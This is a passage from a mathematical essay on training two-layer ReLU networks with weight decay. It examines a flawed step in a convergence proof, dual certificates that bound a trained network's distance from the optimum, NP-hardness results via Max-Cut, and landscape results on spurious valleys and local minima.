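The proof assigns the pattern 1(Xu ≥ 0) to every neuron at the stationary point, including those with zero weights. When u = 0, this formula treats the neuron as active on every example, whatever its pattern was during training. But a stationary point need not be optimal for the patterns of its zero neurons, as the all-zero network showed.

In the one-neuron example (X = 1, y = 1, β = ½), a neuron that starts at u = −1 stays off and shrinks to zero, so its pattern never changes during training. The proof, however, assigns the neuron the pattern "on" at the limit. The program for that pattern has an optimal value of 0.375, but the network's loss is 0.5.

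In that case, we could repair the proof by using the pattern the neuron had on its way to zero. The program for "off" has optimum 0.5, which is correct. But this repair does not always work. Start instead at u = 1 and α = −1, so that the neuron is on but its output has the wrong sign. If u = s and α = −s, one step of gradient descent multiplies both weights by

1 − η(1 + s² + β).

For a step size below 0.4, both weights shrink to zero without changing sign. The neuron is on throughout, and the formula also marks it as on at the limit. A2 holds without exception, and the method converges to a stationary point. The loss there is again 0.5, but the optimum of the program for this pattern is 0.375.

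This initialization is exceptional. The output weight changes sign and the neuron learns the label if |α| is slightly smaller than u, and the neuron switches off if |α| is slightly larger. The example also uses only one neuron, far fewer than the theorem requires. It still shows that the proof's step from the stationary point to the convex program is invalid when neurons vanish, but it doesn't refute the theorem's conclusion for wide networks.

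### How many patterns can survive

The theorem would still hold if enough neurons stayed nonzero and kept their patterns. Counting equations suggests this is impossible at moderate sizes. This argument does not come from the literature, so it deserves more caution than a published theorem.

Take a nonzero neuron with pattern D and no example on its kink. By the stationarity condition for its unit direction û, βû equals XᵀDλ or its opposite, where λ is again the vector of residuals. Since û has length 1,

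‖XᵀDλ‖ = β.

Each distinct pattern D among these neurons adds one equation of this form, but the only unknowns are the n entries of λ. For generic data, more than n such equations have no common solution unless the patterns are related in special ways, which random starting patterns almost never are. A neuron on a kink satisfies a similar equation, with XᵀDλ replaced by its projection from the formula for û, so it counts too. Therefore, at most about n neurons can be nonzero and still have their own initial patterns. There can be other nonzero neurons that are split copies, but copies share a single pattern, so all but one of them must have changed theirs.

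For n = d = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires a width of about 14,700, so about 7,400 initial patterns must survive. At most about 1,000 can survive on nonzero neurons. The rest would have to belong to neurons that have vanished, and the proof fails for those neurons.

Wider networks make the conflict worse. At any n, once m exceeds about 2n, even half of the neurons are more than the count allows. In the lazy regime, by contrast, extra width helps preserve patterns because each neuron has to move less. The difference comes from weight decay, which penalizes length at a fixed rate β that every remaining neuron has to match exactly.

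### What can be said for the assumption

With more examples, the count alone no longer rules out A2. The logarithmic part of the required width grows slowly, and for c = 1 and δ = 0.01, half of it falls below n at about 8,800 examples. Beyond that, a network of width less than about 2n could satisfy all the equations. But each surviving neuron must also end in its original cone, so XᵀDλ or its negative must lie in that cone. This adds n sign conditions per neuron, all on the same λ.

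In the three-point example, a single neuron that starts with the pattern 1, 0, 0 can't converge while keeping that pattern, because the best point in its cone is not stationary. Similarly, the solution of a program with random patterns need not be stationary for the network. Kim and Pilanci's remark that their theorem shows that many stationary points exist within the logarithmic factor therefore also depends on A2.

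Neurons that vanish may also do more for the argument than the proof suggests. Suppose a neuron shrinks to zero without ever leaving the cone of its pattern D. Near the end of training, λ hardly changes, and the neuron approximately follows the linear equations

du/dt = αXᵀDλ − βu and dα/dt = λᵀDXu − βα.

If ‖XᵀDλ‖ were larger than β, the neuron would grow from almost every start (u = 1, α = −1 is an exception). So when a neuron vanishes in this way, we can usually conclude that ‖XᵀDλ‖ ≤ β. Then no new neuron with pattern D could lower the loss, so we can add D to the list of patterns without changing the optimum. This would repair the proof for such neurons.

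However, the neuron also turns under the same equations. The part of u along XᵀDλ shrinks more slowly than the rest, so u ends up pointing along XᵀDλ or in the opposite direction. If neither direction lies in the cone, the neuron leaves the cone before vanishing. With a thousand Gaussian examples, a neuron with a typical pattern is off for about 500 of them, and each of those imposes a sign condition on XᵀDλ that has no evident reason to hold. So most neurons would probably change patterns before they vanish.

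The best defense of A2 is that real training never converges exactly, and far more than n neurons can satisfy equations that only have to hold approximately. This defense requires an approximately stationary point to be approximately optimal for its patterns. A small gradient does not ensure this, because the gradient is tiny near the all-zero network however bad the loss is.

A suitable condition compares each neuron's gradient with its output weight. Suppose that ‖u_j‖ = |α_j| for every neuron, that no example is on a kink, and that for some ρ < 1

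‖∇L with respect to u_j‖ ≤ ρβ|α_j| for every j.

Dividing this gradient by |α_j| gives the slope of the convex objective in the neuron's own block, up to sign. Let p̃ be the optimum of the program for the network's current patterns, and let T and T̃ be the total block lengths of the network and of an optimal solution. Convexity limits how far the loss can be above the optimum:

L(θ) − p̃ ≤ ρβ(T + T̃).

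Since βT ≤ L(θ) and βT̃ ≤ p̃, it follows that

L(θ) ≤ (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) · p̃.

With ρ = ⅓, stopping early would leave the loss at most twice the optimum for the current patterns. Thousands of neurons could remain, since each ‖XᵀDλ‖ would only have to be within a third of β. The condition also detects the failure in the one-neuron example. Along the path from u = 1, α = −1, the gradient divided by |α| is 1 + s² + β, which stays above 1 even as the gradient goes to zero.

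This version is much looser than exact stationarity, but it still restricts the directions of the neurons. For ρ = ⅓, each neuron must point within about 19.5° of XᵀDλ, or of −XᵀDλ if the output weight is negative. At a random start with n = d = 1,000 and random labels of ±1, each neuron is nearly perpendicular to XᵀDλ. During training, each neuron has to turn by a large angle, or XᵀDλ has to turn toward it as the residuals change. A neuron can turn far in exactly the right direction without leaving its cone, but a turn of even an eighth of a degree in an unrelated direction is likely to change the pattern. Showing that thousands of neurons turn the right way would take a separate argument, which Kim and Pilanci do not give.

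Stopping before weight decay has had much effect avoids these changes, but then the condition is unlikely to hold. Theorem 2.5 requires both A2 and an optimal endpoint. A2 is plausible for short runs with large starting weights, but the endpoint is optimal only if the run is long enough for the residuals and the penalty to balance.

### A condition on the final patterns

The convex description of stationary points does not itself require the initial patterns to survive. Suppose the final patterns, with their cone constraints, allow some network to fit the labels exactly, and let T_f be the smallest total length Σ‖z_j‖ of such a network. That network would have loss βT_f. An exactly stationary network with no example on a kink is optimal for its own patterns, so

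L(θ) ≤ βT_f.

In the three-point example, the optimal neuron has the pattern 1, 0, 1. The shortest vector in its cone that fits the labels is (1, −1), with length √2. For β = 0.1, the bound is therefore 0.141, compared with an actual loss of 0.129.

The bound therefore depends on whether the patterns at the end of training can fit the labels with a small total length. Kim and Pilanci's proof shows that a large enough random sample of patterns can do this for Gaussian data. Patterns that had all changed during training would do equally well if they were as varied as a random sample and had cones as wide. The number of surviving neurons is less of an obstacle to this weaker condition, because when n = d even a few patterns may be enough to fit the labels. But if the neurons align early in a few directions, the remaining patterns may be too similar to fit the labels at all.

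Whether training produces varied patterns depends on the path it takes, which the convex programs do not describe. In *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Mercklé, Iutzeler and Redko (2024) explain the work of Wang and colleagues through a few examples. They also discuss the limits of the convex approach and warn that we may not yet be able to discard the nonconvex problem.

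## Certifying a trained network, and why it is hard in the worst case

A trained network can be certified without knowing how training reached its weights. For any data, the dual problem gives a lower bound on p*, and the network's loss can exceed p* by at most the difference between that loss and the bound. The difficult part is checking the dual constraint.

### A lower bound from the residuals

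Let λ = y − ŷ be the residuals of a trained network, and define

μ(λ) = max |λᵀ(Xu)₊| over all u with ‖u‖ = 1.

If μ(λ) ≤ β, then λ is a dual certificate and proves that p* is at least λᵀy − ½‖λ‖². If μ(λ) > β, we can multiply λ by s = β/μ(λ). This brings the maximum down to β, because μ grows in proportion to λ, and so

p* ≥ sλᵀy − ½s²‖λ‖².

In the one-neuron example (X = 1, y = 1, β = ½), the all-zero network has residual 1. The largest value of (u)₊ for u = ±1 is 1, so μ = 1 and we have to halve the residual. The bound is ½ − ⅛ = 0.375. The network's loss is 0.5, so its approximation factor is at most 4/3. The bound happens to equal p*, so the factor is exactly 4/3.

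For stationary networks the bound takes a simpler form. At a stationary point ‖u_j‖ = |α_j| and βα_j = λᵀ(Xu_j)₊ for every neuron, so the whole penalty equals λᵀŷ. The loss is then ½‖λ‖² + λᵀŷ = λᵀy − ½‖λ‖², which is the dual objective at the unscaled residuals. If μ(λ) ≤ β, the network is therefore a global optimum. Otherwise, substituting this into the bound gives p* ≥ sL(θ) + ½s(1 − s)‖λ‖², and hence

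L(θ)/p* ≤ μ(λ)/β.

This holds for all data, every width and every positive β. It also covers the all-zero network. For that network in the one-neuron example, it gives a factor of 2, which is slightly weaker than the 4/3 from the full formula.

When μ(λ) > β, we can improve the network by giving an unused neuron the direction u that attains the maximum and the right output sign. This lowers the loss by up to (μ(λ) − β)²/(2‖(Xu)₊‖²). In the one-neuron example, this is 0.125, the entire gap.

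The next table applies the certificate to three networks for the earlier example with inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), labels 1, 0 and 0, and β = 0.1.

| Network | Loss | μ(λ) | Lower bound on p* | Certified factor | True factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-zero | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.095 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| best with pattern 1, 0, 0 | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.095 | 1.38 | 1.02 |
| global optimum | 0.129 | 0.100 | 0.129 | 1 | 1 |

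The second network is 2% above the optimum, but its certificate guarantees only that it is within 38%. The gap is this large because, near the optimum, the residuals can change much more than the loss. They can differ from the optimal residuals by as much as √(2(L(θ) − p*)), so the certified gap shrinks only like the square root of the true gap. Any λ that satisfies the constraint gives a valid bound, so a better λ would tighten it. The first two networks get the same bound because their residuals point in the same direction.

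### What a sample of patterns can and cannot prove

To guarantee a lower bound on p*, the constraint must hold for every unit vector u. If we check it only on the cones of some patterns, we may underestimate μ, scale the residual too little, and get a number above p*. In the one-neuron example, if we check only the "off" pattern, (u)₊ = 0 throughout its cone, so the residual 1 satisfies the constraint without scaling. The dual objective is then 0.5, although p* is 0.375.

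A stationary network passes this kind of check automatically. It solves the subsampled program for its own three-way patterns, so the optimal value of that program's dual equals the network's loss, and the estimated gap is zero however far that loss is above the global optimum.

Dropping the cone constraints does give a lower bound, q ≤ p*, but only if we keep all the patterns. Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022), in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, also bound p* from above in terms of q:

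p* ≤ q + 2βκ Σ‖r_i‖,

where the r_i solve the unconstrained program and κ is the condition number of some subset of the inputs, meaning the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value. They further state that returning to the cones at most doubles the penalty when the inputs are linearly independent, which would give p* ≤ 2q for all such data. Their own next example refutes this. It uses the inputs (1, h) and (−1, h), which are independent for every h > 0. With h = 0.1, writing r = (2, 0) as a difference of two vectors in the cone "on, on" takes a total length of about 20, ten times the length of r.

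A sample of patterns can still prove that a network is *not* close to optimal, because finding a better network is enough. Mishkin and colleagues did this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They drew Gaussian inputs and labeled them by the sign of a random 100-neuron two-layer network's output, so they knew that some network of this size classifies every example correctly. Four of ten SGD runs ended at suboptimal stationary points, while the convex solver reached perfect training accuracy every time. Its program contained 100 random patterns plus every pattern the SGD runs had produced, so it could represent the networks that SGD found and couldn't do worse than them. SGD can therefore get stuck on Gaussian inputs. This doesn't contradict Kim and Pilanci's theorem, whose factor is far too large to exclude such endpoints at ordinary sizes.

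A larger comparison in the same work covers 438 problems, made from 73 real data sets with six strengths of weight decay each. A method counted as solving a problem if its loss was at most twice the smallest loss any method found. The convex solver for ReLU networks solved 25% more problems than the best of the other methods, even though SGD and Adam each got the best of seven step sizes and three random seeds. So standard training quite often fails to get within a factor of two of the smallest loss found in the time allowed. Its loss could be an even larger multiple of p*, because the smallest loss found is only an upper bound on p*.

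### Testing for global optimality

Wang and colleagues test whether a network is globally optimal by merging split neurons, mapping the network to a point of the full convex program, and checking the KKT conditions there for every block, including the empty ones. If the conditions hold, the network is a global optimum.

For a stationary network, the test amounts to computing μ(λ). Once the residuals are known, the condition for each empty block depends only on that block's pattern and sign. It holds exactly when ±λᵀD_iXu is at most β for every unit vector u in the cone C_i, which we can check by solving one convex problem with d variables and n linear inequalities. Solving all 2P of these problems gives μ(λ), and so gives the certificate for a network that fails the test.

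A network narrower than m* can fail the test and still be the best network of its width, as the best single neuron does in the earlier example with inputs 1 and −1.

Wang and colleagues describe the test as polynomial in n, which is correct for data of fixed rank. With 100 examples in general position, the test solves 400 small problems if the data has rank 2. At rank 10 it solves about 7.7 × 10¹², which would take three months at a million per second. If the rank grows in proportion to n, the number of problems is exponential in n. To certify networks on high-dimensional data, we would need to find μ(λ) without checking every pattern.

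### The longest sum of a subset

Suppose first that no residual is negative. Since (z)₊ is the larger of 0 and z, the sum λᵀ(Xu)₊ is the largest value of Σλ_ix_iᵀu over all subsets S of the examples, where the sum runs over S. For a fixed subset, the best unit vector u points along Σλ_ix_i. Therefore

μ(λ) = max over S of ‖Σ λ_ix_i‖, with the sum over i in S.

So we want the subset of the n vectors λ_ix_i whose sum is longest. In *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training*, Wang and Pilanci (2023) connect this problem to Max-Cut, the standard NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Both problems maximize a quadratic expression over choices of signs.

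We can see the connection by building the data from a graph, with one example per vertex and one input coordinate per edge. Each edge's coordinate is +1 in the row of one endpoint, −1 in the row of the other, and 0 in all other rows. When we add the rows of a subset S, the entries for an edge inside S cancel and an edge leaving S contributes ±1, so the squared length of the sum is the number of edges leaving S. If every residual is 1, μ(λ)² is the size of the largest cut. For a triangle, the rows are (1, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, −1), and the largest cut has two edges, so μ = √2.

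An algorithm that computed μ exactly for all data would therefore solve Max-Cut, and a polynomial-time one would prove P = NP. Gradient ascent on u does not avoid this difficulty, because it only bounds μ from below and a certificate needs an upper bound. It can still prove that a stationary network is suboptimal by finding a violated constraint.

### Is training itself as hard?

Computing μ for a given λ could be hard even if finding a good network were easy, but Wang and Pilanci state that finding one is hard in the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm gets within a relative error of √(84/83) − 1, about 0.6%, of the optimum for every data set, even when all labels are 1. They state this for the hinge loss with weight decay and for the max-margin problem, which asks for the smallest weights such that every example satisfies y_if(x_i) ≥ 1, where f(x_i) is the network's output.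 They extend it to other losses that satisfy a condition on the dual objective, but the squared loss does not satisfy this condition.

The argument starts with a nearly optimal network and the optimal dual vector λ*. At least one of the network's patterns must come within a factor 1 + ε of the largest value the constraint allows at λ*, since otherwise a multiple of λ* would prove the network's loss impossible. That pattern therefore gives a good approximate solution to the subset problem for λ*. The constant comes from an earlier theorem that approximating Max-Cut within a relative error of 1/83 is NP-hard.

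The printed proof has a gap and doesn't establish the constant, though the constant may still be right. An NP-hardness proof has to start from an arbitrary graph and build a training problem whose solution gives the graph's largest cut. This proof starts from a training problem and derives the particular Max-Cut instance defined by λ*. Such instances might be easier than general ones, and their maximum is already known because λ* meets its constraint with equality.

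A short argument using the graph data from above, not taken from a published proof, also covers the squared loss. Let all labels be 1. The all-zero network has residuals y, so it is a global optimum if μ(y) ≤ β. If μ(y) > β, adding one small neuron lowers the loss. The all-zero network is therefore optimal exactly when no cut has more than β² edges. For the triangle, it is optimal when β ≥ √2. Deciding whether a graph has a cut with more than k edges is NP-hard, and setting β² = k + ½ turns this into deciding whether p* is below the loss of the all-zero network. Computing p* exactly is therefore NP-hard at every width, including m = 1.

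For some ε > 0, even getting within a factor 1 + ε of p* is NP-hard, again at every width. The proof uses graphs in which every vertex has one, two or three edges. For some constants c < c′, it is NP-hard to tell whether the largest cut in such a graph contains at most a fraction c of the edges or at least a fraction c′. Let E be the number of edges and β² = cE. In the first case, the all-zero network is optimal and p* = n/2. In the second, a single neuron lowers the loss by at least (√c′ − √c)²E/12, because ‖(Xu)₊‖² is at most 6 for these graphs. Since E is at least n/2, this is a constant fraction of the total loss, so a close enough approximation of p* would distinguish the two cases. A similar calculation works for the hinge loss. This argument gives only a tiny ε, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm that is always within 1% of p*.

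### A bound that can be computed

A relaxation gives an upper bound on μ in polynomial time. Adding one extra sign turns the choice of a subset into a choice of n + 1 signs, collected in a vector z, and μ² becomes the maximum of a quadratic form in z. That form depends only on the matrix Z = zzᵀ, which has ones on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues. Allowing every matrix with these two properties gives a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard methods solve efficiently. Its value is at least μ² and at most π/2 times μ². For residuals without negative entries, the square root of this value therefore overestimates μ by a factor of at most √(π/2), about 1.25.

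In practice, residuals have both signs, so we split λ into its positive entries λ⁺ and the absolute values of its negative entries λ⁻. Terms of the opposite sign can only reduce the sum, so μ(λ) is at most the larger of μ(λ⁺) and μ(λ⁻), and the relaxation bounds both. This gives a polynomial-time certificate for any network on any data, but it can be loose because it ignores cancellation. At the global optimum of the three-point example, μ(λ) is 0.1 but μ(λ⁺) is 0.141, so even with exact values for the two parts we would certify a factor of about 1.4 for an optimal network.

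Wang and Pilanci use the same relaxation to construct a network. When all labels are 1, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Maximize the dual objective with the relaxed constraint in place of the exact one. The solution satisfies the exact constraint, so it gives a valid lower bound. For the max-margin problem this bound is at least √(2/π), about 80%, of the optimum.
2. Take the matrix Z that solves the relaxation at this λ, draw Gaussian vectors with covariance Z, and keep only the signs of their entries. Each sign vector gives an activation pattern that some neuron really has.
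3. Solve the unconstrained program with these patterns. With a number of patterns that grows like log n, times a factor that depends on the data, its value is within about 25% of the optimum with high probability.

This procedure is a version of Goemans and Williamson's rounding method for Max-Cut. Like Kim and Pilanci's algorithm, it samples patterns at random, but it draws them from a distribution fitted to the data and labels and doesn't require Gaussian inputs. It outputs a gated ReLU network. A ReLU network with the same outputs may need much larger weights if the cones are narrow, so the 25% figure applies to the optimal value and not to a ReLU network that a user could deploy.

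With two classes, labeled 1 and −1, the guarantee depends on the inner products between inputs.

| Data | Condition | Guarantee in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| orthogonally separable | inner products at least 0 within a class and at most 0 between classes | exact optimum |
| negatively correlated | inner products at most 0 between classes | within a factor of 1.25 |
| general | none | within a factor of 1.25/(1 − c) |

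In the orthogonally separable case, all the vectors λ_ix_i of one class point in broadly the same direction, so the longest sum includes all of them and no search over subsets is needed. Training splits into one small convex problem per class, and two neurons are enough. For negatively correlated data, training still splits by class, but each class needs its own search over subsets.

For general data, c compares the two classes at the optimal dual vector. It is the ratio of the lengths of the longest subset sum in each class, with the smaller length divided by the larger. (The inequality in the printed condition on c is reversed.) The guarantee is good if one length is much larger than the other, but useless if they are nearly equal. With Gaussian inputs and random labels, the classes are statistically alike, so c should be close to 1. At c = 0.95 the factor is already 25. c is also unknown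 in advance, since it depends on the solution. In this case Wang and Pilanci claim only an estimate of the optimal value, not a network that attains it.

### Narrow networks without weight decay

Most other hardness results concern training networks with few neurons and no weight decay. In 2020 Goel and colleagues proved that minimizing the squared error of a single ReLU neuron is NP-hard. They proved the same for networks with two or more neurons, even if some network of that size fits the labels exactly. Boob and colleagues proved NP-hardness for two hidden neurons whose combined output passes through another ReLU. In 2023 Froese and Hertrich showed that training is NP-hard even for two-dimensional inputs, if the number of neurons can grow with the data.

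These problems are hard because the networks have too few neurons. Wang and colleagues explain why width helps when there is no penalty. With about n neurons or more, the vectors (Xu_j)₊ will very likely span the space of all possible outputs, so fitting the labels exactly only requires solving linear equations for the output weights. Weight decay makes training hard again at every width, because the network has to fit the labels with small weights.

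In low dimension the comparison reverses. With weight decay and at least m* neurons, solving the full convex program finds the optimum in polynomial time for every fixed rank. Froese and Hertrich showed that no algorithm can do this for narrow networks without weight decay, unless P = NP.

### Which conjectures the hardness results rest on

If a problem is NP-hard, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP, and whether P = NP is still open. Some sharper statements relied on two other conjectures, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture. In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the first and a proof of the second, both with versions in the proof-checking language Lean.

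The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it, as Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic (2026) published another refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier had used the hypothesis to argue that brute-force training, whose running time has the input dimension in the exponent of n, is essentially the best possible. Goel and colleagues had used a stronger form of it for some of their bounds on how fast the running time must grow as the permitted error shrinks. The refutation removes the support for these bounds but doesn't supply a faster training algorithm, and the bounds may still be true.

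Wang and colleagues remark that, unless P = NP, training takes time exponential in the dimension in the worst case. That is too strong, because P ≠ NP rules out polynomial time but not subexponential running times such as 2^√d.

By contrast, OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, as Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. Hardness results that had assumed the conjecture are therefore now NP-hardness results. For Max-Cut, it is now known to be NP-hard to guarantee more than about 0.879 of the largest cut, the ratio that Goemans and Williamson's algorithm achieves. Previously, this was known only for ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941. Since μ² is the size of the largest cut for graph data, approximating μ within any factor below about 1.067 is NP-hard even for such data.

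For general data, a stronger hardness result holds without the conjecture. Briët, Regev and Saket showed that approximating the maximum of a quadratic form without negative eigenvalues over choices of signs is NP-hard for any ratio better than 2/π. If the data contain each input together with its negative, and every residual is 1, the subset problem is to choose a sign for each input so that the signed sum is as long as possible. The squared length of this sum is a quadratic form without negative eigenvalues, and every such form arises in this way. Approximating μ within any factor below √(π/2) is therefore NP-hard, so the semidefinite relaxation gives the best polynomial-time bound for residuals without negative entries, unless P = NP.

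| Result | Basis before October 2026 | Basis now |
|---|---|---|
| computing p* with weight decay is NP-hard at every width | P ≠ NP | P ≠ NP |
| training one neuron without weight decay is NP-hard | P ≠ NP | P ≠ NP |
| training narrow networks on two-dimensional inputs is NP-hard | P ≠ NP | P ≠ NP |
| brute force is essentially optimal as the dimension grows | Exponential Time Hypothesis | none |
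| no polynomial-time bound on μ is always within a factor below 1.25 | P ≠ NP | P ≠ NP |
| no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees more than 0.879 of the largest cut | Unique Games Conjecture | P ≠ NP |

### Hard data and typical data

Kim and Pilanci's sampling theorem, which gives a polynomial-time algorithm with an approximation factor of order √log n, is compatible with all of these results. The hardness proofs rule out polynomial-time algorithms that achieve a factor very close to 1 on every data set. The theorem allows a much larger factor and covers only Gaussian inputs, with a small probability of failure. The graph data above are very different from Gaussian data, since each input has at most three nonzero entries and the pattern of overlaps between inputs encodes the whole graph.

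Despite worst-case hardness, an algorithm can sometimes get provably close to the optimum. Wang and Pilanci's algorithm comes within 25% of it for any inputs, provided that all labels are 1, the loss is one they cover, and a gated network is acceptable. No comparable guarantee is known from either line of work for data with balanced classes. Kim and Pilanci's theorem covers such data if the inputs are Gaussian, but with a far weaker approximation factor.

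The theorem bounds the loss in advance for most data sets of a certain kind, so its bound cannot improve when training goes well. A certificate applies to one network, and its bound approaches a factor of 1 as the network approaches the optimum, if we can compute μ. None of the hardness results here concern random inputs, so it remains unclear whether a polynomial-time method can compute good certificates for typical high-dimensional data.

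### Recognizing a stationary point

The results on stationary points raise the more basic question of how to tell whether a network is at one. For a smooth function, we compute the gradient and check that it is small. This test can fail near a kink. The function |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at its minimum, so we can't tell from the size of the slope whether the minimum is near.

Tian and So (2025), in *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions*, study functions made of finitely many flat pieces, written as a difference h − g of two convex functions of the same kind. They prove that deciding whether the Clarke subdifferential at a given point contains a vector of length at most ε is NP-hard for every ε below ½. Deciding whether the point is a local minimum is co-NP-hard, so proving that it is one is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no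 solution. They also prove an NP-hardness result for the loss of convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

One polynomial-time test computes the subdifferentials of h and g separately and looks for a short vector in their difference. This difference can be larger than the true subdifferential, as the earlier example |x| − |x| showed, so the test may accept points that are not stationary. Tian and So find the exact condition under which the difference equals the true subdifferential. Checking this condition can take exponential time. For two-layer ReLU networks, however, the subdifferentials are zonotopes, which are sums of line segments, and for zonotopes the condition reduces to a simple one that we can check in polynomial time.

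For a single hidden neuron, the condition concerns the examples on its kink. Some of them bend the loss upward and the others bend it downward, and the spans of these two groups of inputs must share only the zero vector. This holds whenever the inputs on the kink are linearly independent. If the data are in general position, meaning that any d inputs are linearly independent, it holds for every nonzero neuron, because at most d − 1 inputs can be orthogonal to the same nonzero vector. So the exact test is easy for two-layer networks on typical data, and the hardness comes from special data and more complicated architectures.

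In practice, training stops near a kink, not on it. Tian and So therefore give a second test, which checks whether some point within distance δ of the current weights is stationary up to ε. The algorithm finds the pieces of the function that are almost tied at the current point, moves to the nearest point where they tie exactly, and applies the exact test there. If that test fails, the algorithm halves its tolerance and tries again. When the iterates converge to a stationary point, the second test eventually succeeds, so it provides a stopping rule for subgradient methods, but it doesn't give the number of steps needed in advance. For any number of steps T, any step sizes and any starting point, there is a function of two variables on which the subgradient method stays away from all approximately stationary points for the first T steps.

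A dual certificate avoids these difficulties because its lower bound on p* holds whether or not the network is stationary. Even the simple form L(θ)/p* ≤ μ(λ)/β requires only that each neuron's input and output weights have equal length and that the derivative of the loss with respect to its output weight is zero. Rescaling the neuron ensures the first condition without raising the loss. The second involves an ordinary derivative, which exists even when the neuron is on a kink.

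## When every local minimum is global

A certificate applies to one network at a time. Landscape theorems are meant to cover every point where training could stop, and they usually require a wide enough network. The required width depends on the guarantee. For ReLU networks with weight decay, it ranges from about n neurons to a number exponential in n.

### Valleys, local minima and stationary points

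A stationary point is spurious if it is not a global minimum. The strongest guarantee would be that L has no spurious stationary points, but the all-zero network is a stationary point of L, so this guarantee fails unless that network is optimal. A weaker guarantee is that no local minimum is spurious.

The absence of spurious valleys is an even weaker condition. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) defines a spurious valley as a connected component of a sublevel set {θ : L(θ) ≤ c} that contains no global minimum. If there are none, a continuous path leads from every point to a global minimum without the loss rising.

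With weight decay, sublevel sets are bounded, so every spurious valley has a lowest point, and that point is a spurious local minimum. But a spurious local minimum need not lie in a spurious valley, because it can be on a plateau. For the function (1 − max{x, 0})² from the first section, every x < 0 is a spurious local minimum. As x increases, the function stays constant until x = 0 and then decreases to its global minimum at x = 1, so there is no spurious valley.

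Weight decay does not remove such plateaus, because neurons can still split. In the earlier example, with inputs 1 and −1, both labels 1 and β = 0.1, the lowest possible loss is 0.595 with one neuron and 0.19 with two. A network of m ≥ 2 neurons with u_j = α_j > 0 and Σu_j² = 0.9 outputs 0.9 on the first input and 0 on the second, for a loss of 0.595. Small changes to the weights leave every neuron off for the second input, and 0.9 is already the best output on the first. These weights are therefore a spurious local minimum at every width from 2 up.

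This point is not in a spurious valley. Shifting weight from one neuron to the others while keeping Σu_j² at 0.9 changes neither the outputs nor the penalty. Once that neuron reaches zero, it can grow again with a negative input weight and fit the second label, which lowers the loss to 0.19. Gradient descent does not follow this path because the gradient is zero along the plateau.

### Without weight decay

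Venturi and colleagues proved that, without weight decay, n hidden neurons are enough to remove all spurious valleys on n examples, for any continuous activation function and any convex loss. Each neuron has a vector of its outputs on the n examples. If these vectors span every output the network could produce on the examples, we can move the output weights in a straight line to their optimum, and the loss never rises because it is convex in those weights. If they do not, at least one neuron's vector is a linear combination of the others. We can then transfer its output weight to the other neurons without changing the network's outputs. Its input weights no longer affect the loss, so we can turn them in a new direction and repeat the process. The argument fails with weight decay because these moves can increase the penalty.

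The bound depends on having finitely many examples. Venturi and colleagues construct cases with arbitrarily bad valleys at every width, for a continuous distribution of inputs and most activation functions that are not polynomials. They show that random starts usually avoid the worst of these valleys. For activations such as the ReLU, there is with high probability a path from the random start along which the loss never increases, and it ends at a gap from the minimum loss that shrinks like 1/m, up to logarithmic factors.

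The more recent *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) proves a theorem about stationary points for many deep architectures, including transformers, under squared error without weight decay. Outside a particular set of weights with zero volume, every stationary point is a global minimum. The gradient is the transpose of the network's derivative matrix times the vector of residuals, so if the matrix's rows are linearly independent, the gradient is zero only when every residual is zero. In the paper's main example, the rows are independent for almost all weights once one layer near the output has more neurons than the number of examples times the number of output dimensions.

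This does not guarantee that training avoids bad stationary points. The set of stationary points of any nonconstant analytic function (one given locally by a power series) has zero volume, so the exceptional set could contain all the bad ones. Wang warns that gradient descent may approach stationary points in the exceptional set from outside it.

The theorem also requires analytic activation functions, which excludes the ReLU. Without weight decay, the parameter settings that turn every ReLU neuron off for every example fill a region of positive volume, and every point in it is stationary. Weight decay adds a term to the gradient, so the residuals need not be zero at a stationary point even when the derivative matrix has full rank.

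### With weight decay, valleys disappear at moderate width

Wang and colleagues proved that L has no spurious valleys when m is at least n + 1 + m*. Since m* is at most n + 1, a width of 2(n + 1) suffices.

Their path first rescales the neurons so that ‖u_j‖ = |α_j|. If more than n + 1 neurons are nonzero, Carathéodory's argument from the convex program lets us shift length between them, keeping the outputs and the total length fixed, until one becomes zero. Repeating this leaves at least m* zero neurons, enough to hold an optimal network. As t goes from 0 to 1, we then scale the old neurons' vectors |α_j|u_j by 1 − t and the optimal ones by t. The loss along this last part of the path is at most a convex function of t that starts at the current loss, ends at p* and never increases.

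Kim and colleagues lower the required width to n + 1. They also show that the path can end at any chosen global minimum and that every sublevel set is connected. Both papers state at some point that such widths remove all spurious local minima, but the example with inputs 1 and −1 contradicts this. The results instead exclude *strict* spurious local minima, where every other nearby point has a higher loss.

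Kim and colleagues also describe how the set of global minima becomes connected as the network widens. In their example, the inputs are −√3 and √3, both labels are 1, a constant second input acts as a bias, and β = 0.1. One neuron that uses only the bias can fit both labels with a vector of length 1. Two neurons can fit one label each with vectors of length ½, so the total length is the same. After the usual shrinkage, both solutions have loss 0.0975.

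At width 1, only the one-neuron solution fits. At width 2, splitting that neuron produces a curve of global minima, while the two-neuron solution is isolated because it has no spare neuron. At width 3, mixtures of the two solutions also fit, and they connect all the global minima. In general, let M* be the largest number of neurons in an optimal network whose output vectors are linearly independent. Isolated global minima exist up to width M*, and the set of global minima is connected from width min{m* + M*, n + 1}.

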